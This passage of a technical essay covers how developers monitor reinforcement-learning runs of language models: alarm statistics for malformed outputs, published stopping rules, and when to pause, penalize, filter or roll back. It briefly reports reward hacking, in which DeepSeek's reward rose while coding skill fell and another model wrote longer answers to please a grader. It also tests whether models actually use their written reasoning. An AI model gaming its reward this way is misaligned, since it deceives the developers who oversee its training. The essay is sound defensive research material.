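Neither grade shows whether the model used the steps. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In the sum from the first section, the model writes −661.119 as an intermediate result and adds 740.756 to get 79.637. If someone changes the intermediate result to −651.119 and lets the model continue, a model that relies on the text should answer 89.637. If it still answers 79.637, it either noticed the error or wasn't using that line. One altered sum isn't enough to tell which, but if altered steps rarely change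 the answer and the model never remarks on them, it probably isn't using the written reasoning to reach its answers.

The most direct test of step 3 is to train a short branch without the reward. The developer copies a checkpoint and trains both copies on the same questions with the same sampling settings, but removes the format or language reward from one. If the symptom returns in that branch, the pressure that produced it was still there. Accuracy on held-out tasks then helps to show whether the symptom matters. If the branch drifts into English and does as well as before, the reward was suppressing a harmless behavior. If accuracy is stagnating in both branches and malformed outputs return only in the one without the reward, the reward was probably hiding a fault.

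The branch takes slightly more compute than the other checks. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so a branch of 100 steps would have added about 1% to its training. But 100 steps may be too few. The Ukrainian run moved into English between about steps 100 and 250, and the language consistency of DeepSeek's 7B model declined gradually over thousands of steps. The branch is therefore informative if the symptom returns quickly, but if it hasn't returned within 100 steps, it may just need longer.

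Removing the format or language scores also means that the branch learns nothing from groups in which every answer is correct, so small differences in accuracy between the copies may have nothing to do with masking. Running two or three branches from the same checkpoint would at least show how much of the difference is due to chance.

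## When should these signals stop a training run?

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows the kind of failure a stopping rule must catch. DeepSeek was training a model with a helpfulness reward from a network that predicts preferences. Over about 700 steps, the reward rose while the model got worse at programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. The share of problems it solved on the first try fell by at most eight percentage points, because the chart's scale runs from 0.28 to 0.36.

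DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and points to biases in such networks. Practice on general requests might also have eroded the model's programming skill even with a perfect reward, and one curve can't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, a developer who watched only the reward would have let the run continue. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's remedy was to limit preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

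DeepSeek doesn't report whether the form of the outputs changed in the Codeforces run, but form can stay normal while quality falls. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a model with scores from a grading rubric. On 81 held-out prompts, the average score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45, while format compliance stayed stable. Counting malformed outputs would have given no warning. (The training score did fall in the last two of the five passes through the data, unlike DeepSeek's reward.)

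The decision to stop a run should usually depend on held-out accuracy. Malformed outputs or mixed languages are mainly reasons to look more closely, unless the model produces almost nothing usable. Held-out accuracy is noisy too. For a model that solves about a third of the problems, a drop of eight points between two checkpoints is about 2.7 standard deviations if each checkpoint is tested on a separate set of 500 problems, but only 1.2 if each set has 100.

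### How many malformed outputs are too many?

Suppose a batch has the same shape as DeepSeek's, with 32 questions and 16 outputs for each, or 512 in all. Normally 1% of the outputs are malformed, and one step has 15 malformed outputs. If each output fails independently of the others, that is a lot:

```
mean                = 512 × 0.01               = 5.12
standard deviation  = sqrt(512 × 0.01 × 0.99)  = 2.25
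distance from mean  = (15 − 5.12) / 2.25       = 4.4 standard deviations
```

A healthy run would reach 15 or more in about one step out of 3,800, which means two or three false alarms over a run as long as R1-Zero's.

But the 16 outputs to a question share a prompt, so whatever confuses the model in one of them may confuse it in the others. In the extreme case, either all 16 fail or none does:

```
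mean                = 16 × 32 × 0.01               = 5.12
standard deviation  = 16 × sqrt(32 × 0.01 × 0.99)  = 9.01
distance from mean  = (15 − 5.12) / 9.01           = 1.1 standard deviations
```

The count can then only be 0, 16, 32 and so on. At least one question fails in more than a quarter of healthy steps, and each time an alarm set at 15 would go off. To make false alarms about as rare as before, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 64 malformed outputs, or four failed questions.

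Real runs lie somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between outputs to the same question, the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + 15ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | Distance of 15 from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.56 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 5.28 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 9.01 | 1.1 |

Even a weak correlation between failures makes a big difference, and there is some evidence that failures cluster. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), 27 of 1,500 calls to the model MiniMax M2.5 got stuck repeating a paragraph and returned nothing. These failures clustered by source item, and one item failed in every version of the prompt. However, the calls ran at temperature 0, and 25 of the 27 finished when the researchers repeated them at temperature 1. Clustering is therefore probably weaker in training, where sampling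 is more random.

A developer can set the threshold without knowing ρ in advance, because the spread of the counts over a few hundred healthy steps of the same run already reflects it. It also helps to count the questions with at least one malformed output. If all 15 malformed outputs come from one question, the problem is probably in that question, whereas 15 from 15 different questions suggest that something has changed in the model or the software.

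The alarm threshold can be lower if several steps in a row must exceed it. In the extreme case above, at least two questions fail in about 4% of healthy steps, but three such steps in a row occur only about once every 15,000 steps. An alarm that requires at least 32 malformed outputs in each of three successive steps would therefore rarely be a false alarm.

*EmbodyAgent* (2026) gives an example of why it can be right to wait before stopping a run. It describes a model that learned ten simulated robot tasks by writing code. Runtime errors spiked in rounds 6 and 7 of training and went away immediately, but a second wave began in round 21 and lasted more than ten rounds. Under a rule to stop only if errors stayed high for three rounds, training would have continued through the first spike and stopped during the second wave.

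The figure of one in 15,000 assumes that the steps are independent, which they may not be. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 outputs at a time from the same weights and divided them among 16 steps, so three bad steps in a row might reflect a single bad round of sampling. Checking the malformed rate over the whole round detects smaller increases. Even if outputs to the same question always fail together, a threshold four standard deviations above the mean is 2.8% for a round, compared with 8.0% for a single step.

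Waiting for three rounds takes 48 steps, but the run by Zhang and colleagues collapsed four steps after the rollout that first showed the problem. A sensible alarm therefore has two levels. It goes off immediately for a very large rise, but only after a small rise has lasted. In that run, an immediate threshold of 50% of turns with rejected calls would have set off the alarm by step 95, two steps before the collapse.

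### What to check before blaming the model

Many alarms have causes outside the model's weights, so it makes sense to start with the checks that need only saved outputs and settings. These checks take little work, and a mistake there makes every later comparison unreliable.

The first things to check are the parser and the prompt template. The developer can run the current parser on outputs from before the alarm. If it rejects outputs that were accepted then, the parser has changed. Verma describes format errors that are common in evaluation but absent in training, usually because the two use different templates. Verma recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the finished template, with every run so that any change is easy to spot.

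The limits on length and turns come next. In *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrote up to 250,000 tokens for each of 500 programming problems and produced no code for 21 of them. When the researchers applied a limit of 128,000 tokens to the same outputs, the number rose to 35, so the limit alone can raise the failure count by two thirds. Raising the limit can also make a model look suddenly better. R1-Zero's accuracy and output length both jumped at step 8,200, where DeepSeek doubled the limit.

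Tightening a limit during training may cause a dip in reward that recovers with further training. *BuggyMLE* (2026) describes a training run for machine-learning engineering agents in which the developers lowered the maximum number of turns partway through a stage. The reward fell and then recovered, and the held-out score rose from 0.44 to 0.63 by the checkpoint they selected.

The third check is the sampling temperature. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports an experiment with a simple game in which Gemma 4 31B hit a 256-token limit in 199 of 3,024 replies at a temperature of 2. Such truncation was concentrated at the highest temperatures. The temperature in use may differ from the one in the settings file. Verma found that vLLM switched to temperature 0 without warning when a request was for only one output.

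The inference software comes next, since it can produce garbled text from sound weights, as the faulty hosting of R1 seems to have done. The most useful measurement is how closely the sampler's token probabilities match the trainer's. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, says that the correlation between the two rose from somewhere in the 0.90s to above 0.99 when the developers increased the numerical precision of the model's output layer. The reward didn't grow until they made this change.

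Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *LEGO-RL* that correlations stayed above 0.99 in successful training of coding agents. In a run that collapsed, the correlation fell below 0.95 eight steps before they stopped it by hand. The model had begun to write commands as ordinary prose instead of calling tools. A count of rejected calls would miss this because there is no call to reject, so it is worth also counting turns without a call.

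If the alarm concerns language mixing in mathematics, the classifier may be mislabeling formulas. Suppose it assigns the wrong language to 5% of formula lines. A 200-line chain of thought with 40 formula lines then has two mislabeled lines and a consistency of 0.99. With 160 formula lines, it has eight mislabeled lines and a consistency of 0.96. A model that starts to write more algebra would therefore appear to mix languages more, even if it used no foreign words. Reading a sample of the flagged lines is enough to detect this error.

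The last check is whether the mix of tasks has changed. If 0.5% of outputs are malformed in mathematics and 3% in tool use, the overall rate doubles from 1% to 2% when tool use grows from a fifth of the batch to three fifths. Separate alarms for each type of task avoid this kind of false alarm. But a new mix can also harm training. MiniMax found that synthetic reasoning data led to repetitive outputs and destabilized training on long outputs, so it used less of that data.

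### What rules do developers publish?

Verma's guide gives the most explicit advice, based on experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters on one or a few graphics processors. It recommends watching entropy, the average and spread of the rewards, the KL divergence from the reference model, gradient size, and the rate of format errors. According to Verma, most failing runs show trouble in these measurements 30 to 100 steps before the reward falls. Zhang and colleagues had much less warning, so developers can't count on having that long.

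Verma advises stopping a run only when several signals indicate a problem. The run should stop if entropy stays low, the rewards have stopped varying, and held-out accuracy is flat or falling. If entropy is low but the rewards still vary and held-out accuracy is rising, Verma advises saving a checkpoint and continuing, because some of Verma's runs kept improving at low entropy. Language mixing alone is likewise not a reason to stop, since it often rises along with accuracy.

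A table in the guide recommends stopping if format errors are frequent only in evaluation, while the sample code stops the run whenever their rate exceeds a ceiling, which it doesn't specify. Verma suggests a limit of about 5% for format and tool-call errors, but this is for deciding whether to accept a finished checkpoint. The guide's other starting values, an entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps and a KL divergence above roughly 0.5, are warning levels and not enough to stop a run on their own. Verma says to adjust them to the task.

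Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, publish a rule for returning to an earlier checkpoint. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to research questions on the web, with batches of 512 rollouts, 16 for each question. Their rule applies when both of these conditions hold for several checks in a row:

```
H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H       entropy has dropped sharply
|a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a     the score for correct answers has leveled off
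```

Here H and a are moving averages of the entropy and the answer score at step u, w is the window length, and the two δs are tolerances. The answer score leaves out bonuses and penalties for behavior, such as a deduction for repeated searches, so changes in these can't mask a plateau. Tai and colleagues don't give values for w, the tolerances or the number of checks. Their rule doesn't use malformed calls, although their reward function gives zero to any rollout with more than one tool call in the same turn.

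*MiniMax-M1* gives exact thresholds for stopping a single output while the run continues. The sampler halts an output when 3,000 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. MiniMax chose this rule because long repetitive outputs led to updates large enough to threaten the training, and repetition varies too much for simple text matching to catch.

In practice, the rule applies only when the model gives every token a probability very close to 1, as it does in a loop. If every token had a probability of exactly 0.99, the chance of sampling 3,000 of them in a row would be about 8 in 100 trillion, compared with 74% at 0.9999. A model copying out a long file might also trigger the rule, so a developer of coding agents would have to test it first.

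MiniMax also used measurements to decide when to move to a harder stage. It raised the maximum output length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in steps, taking each step once the perplexity of the outputs (a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model) had settled and the longest 1% of outputs were approaching the current limit. Late in each stage, the ends of long outputs could become garbled as perplexity rose. MiniMax attributes this to wrong outputs lengthening faster than correct ones, which concentrated the penalties near the maximum length. It responded with the rule against repetition, a different weighting of long outputs and smaller updates.

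Neither Verma, nor Tai and colleagues, nor *MiniMax-M1* gives a rate of malformed outputs, a degree of language mixing or a legibility grade at which to stop a run. A universal threshold would be of limited use anyway, because a rate of malformed outputs that is normal for an agent with many tools could be alarming for a model that only has to put a number in a box.

### Pause, penalize, filter or roll back?

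The published rules and the evidence on each signal support decisions along these lines, once the developer has ruled out a fault in the software:

| What the measurements show | Decision |
|---|---|
| A brief rise in malformed outputs, or more language mixing with steady or rising accuracy | Continue |
| A rise in malformed or garbled outputs that lasts for several rounds of sampling, with steady held-out accuracy | Save a checkpoint and investigate while training continues |
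| Mostly unusable outputs, or a sudden gap between the sampler and the trainer | Pause immediately |
| Falling held-out accuracy in repeated tests, even if the reward is rising | Pause, find the cause, and return to a checkpoint from before the fall |

A lasting switch to another language also belongs in the last row if users need to read the reasoning in their own.

A pause keeps the current weights and gives the developer time to investigate, but it fixes nothing and leaves expensive hardware idle. Continuing can also waste computing time. From step 6 onward, Tai and colleagues took about 25 minutes on average to generate the rollouts for a single step, so ten wasted steps would take them more than four hours. A developer with a saved checkpoint risks only this wasted time by continuing, so a mild alarm doesn't justify a pause.

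A penalty makes sense if the model still succeeds often enough to learn from the difference. In the robot experiment, each part of the code that failed to run reduced the reward by 0.05. The developers also cut off rollouts after loops of four errors and replaced any that reached a million tokens. By round 64, errors had fallen from 69 to 14 per 100 test episodes, and the success rate had risen from the mid-30s to 84%. Stopping that run permanently when errors peaked would have been a mistake. But *EmbodyAgent* doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rollout limits, and a small penalty alone failed in the run by Zhang and colleagues.

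Filtering is the better choice when the model isn't responsible for the failure. Du and colleagues give no weight to rollouts that failed because the surrounding software crashed, but keep valid rollouts that the model didn't finish. Penalizing a crash would teach the model to avoid whatever it was doing at the time. When the model is at fault, filtering prevents lucky successes from reinforcing its faults but doesn't directly discourage them. Filtering also becomes more wasteful as the faults spread. A batch of 512 outputs loses about five when 1% are malformed, but 307 when 60% are.

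Sometimes the right response is to repair the grader. MiniMax monitored whether its model was writing longer answers to score higher with a grading network without solving more tasks. When this happened, MiniMax immediately recalibrated the network. Recalibration would suit DeepSeek's helpfulness problem better than any penalty on the form of the output.

Of these measures, only rolling back removes what the model has already learned. It is most useful when held-out accuracy has fallen, which is common in long runs. Held-out performance eventually declined in all three training runs in *BuggyMLE*, after step 150 in one and after step 400 in another. The developers kept the checkpoint with the best held-out score from each run. That score is somewhat inflated, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck, so the chosen checkpoint needs a final test on fresh problems.

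Restarting with the same settings risks the same failure. When their rule applied, Tai and colleagues restored the weights and the optimizer's internal state from step 20, increased the bonus for random choices and lowered the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. Entropy recovered, and the held-out score rose above that of the original run. They changed both settings at once and show only one restart, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

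A rollback also requires a checkpoint from before the trouble began. Verma recommends keeping only two saved checkpoints, so that disks don't fill up, and copying them to separate storage. A run that saves every ten steps and has no such copies can go back at most 20 steps, fewer than the 27 that Zhang and colleagues went back in their first restart.
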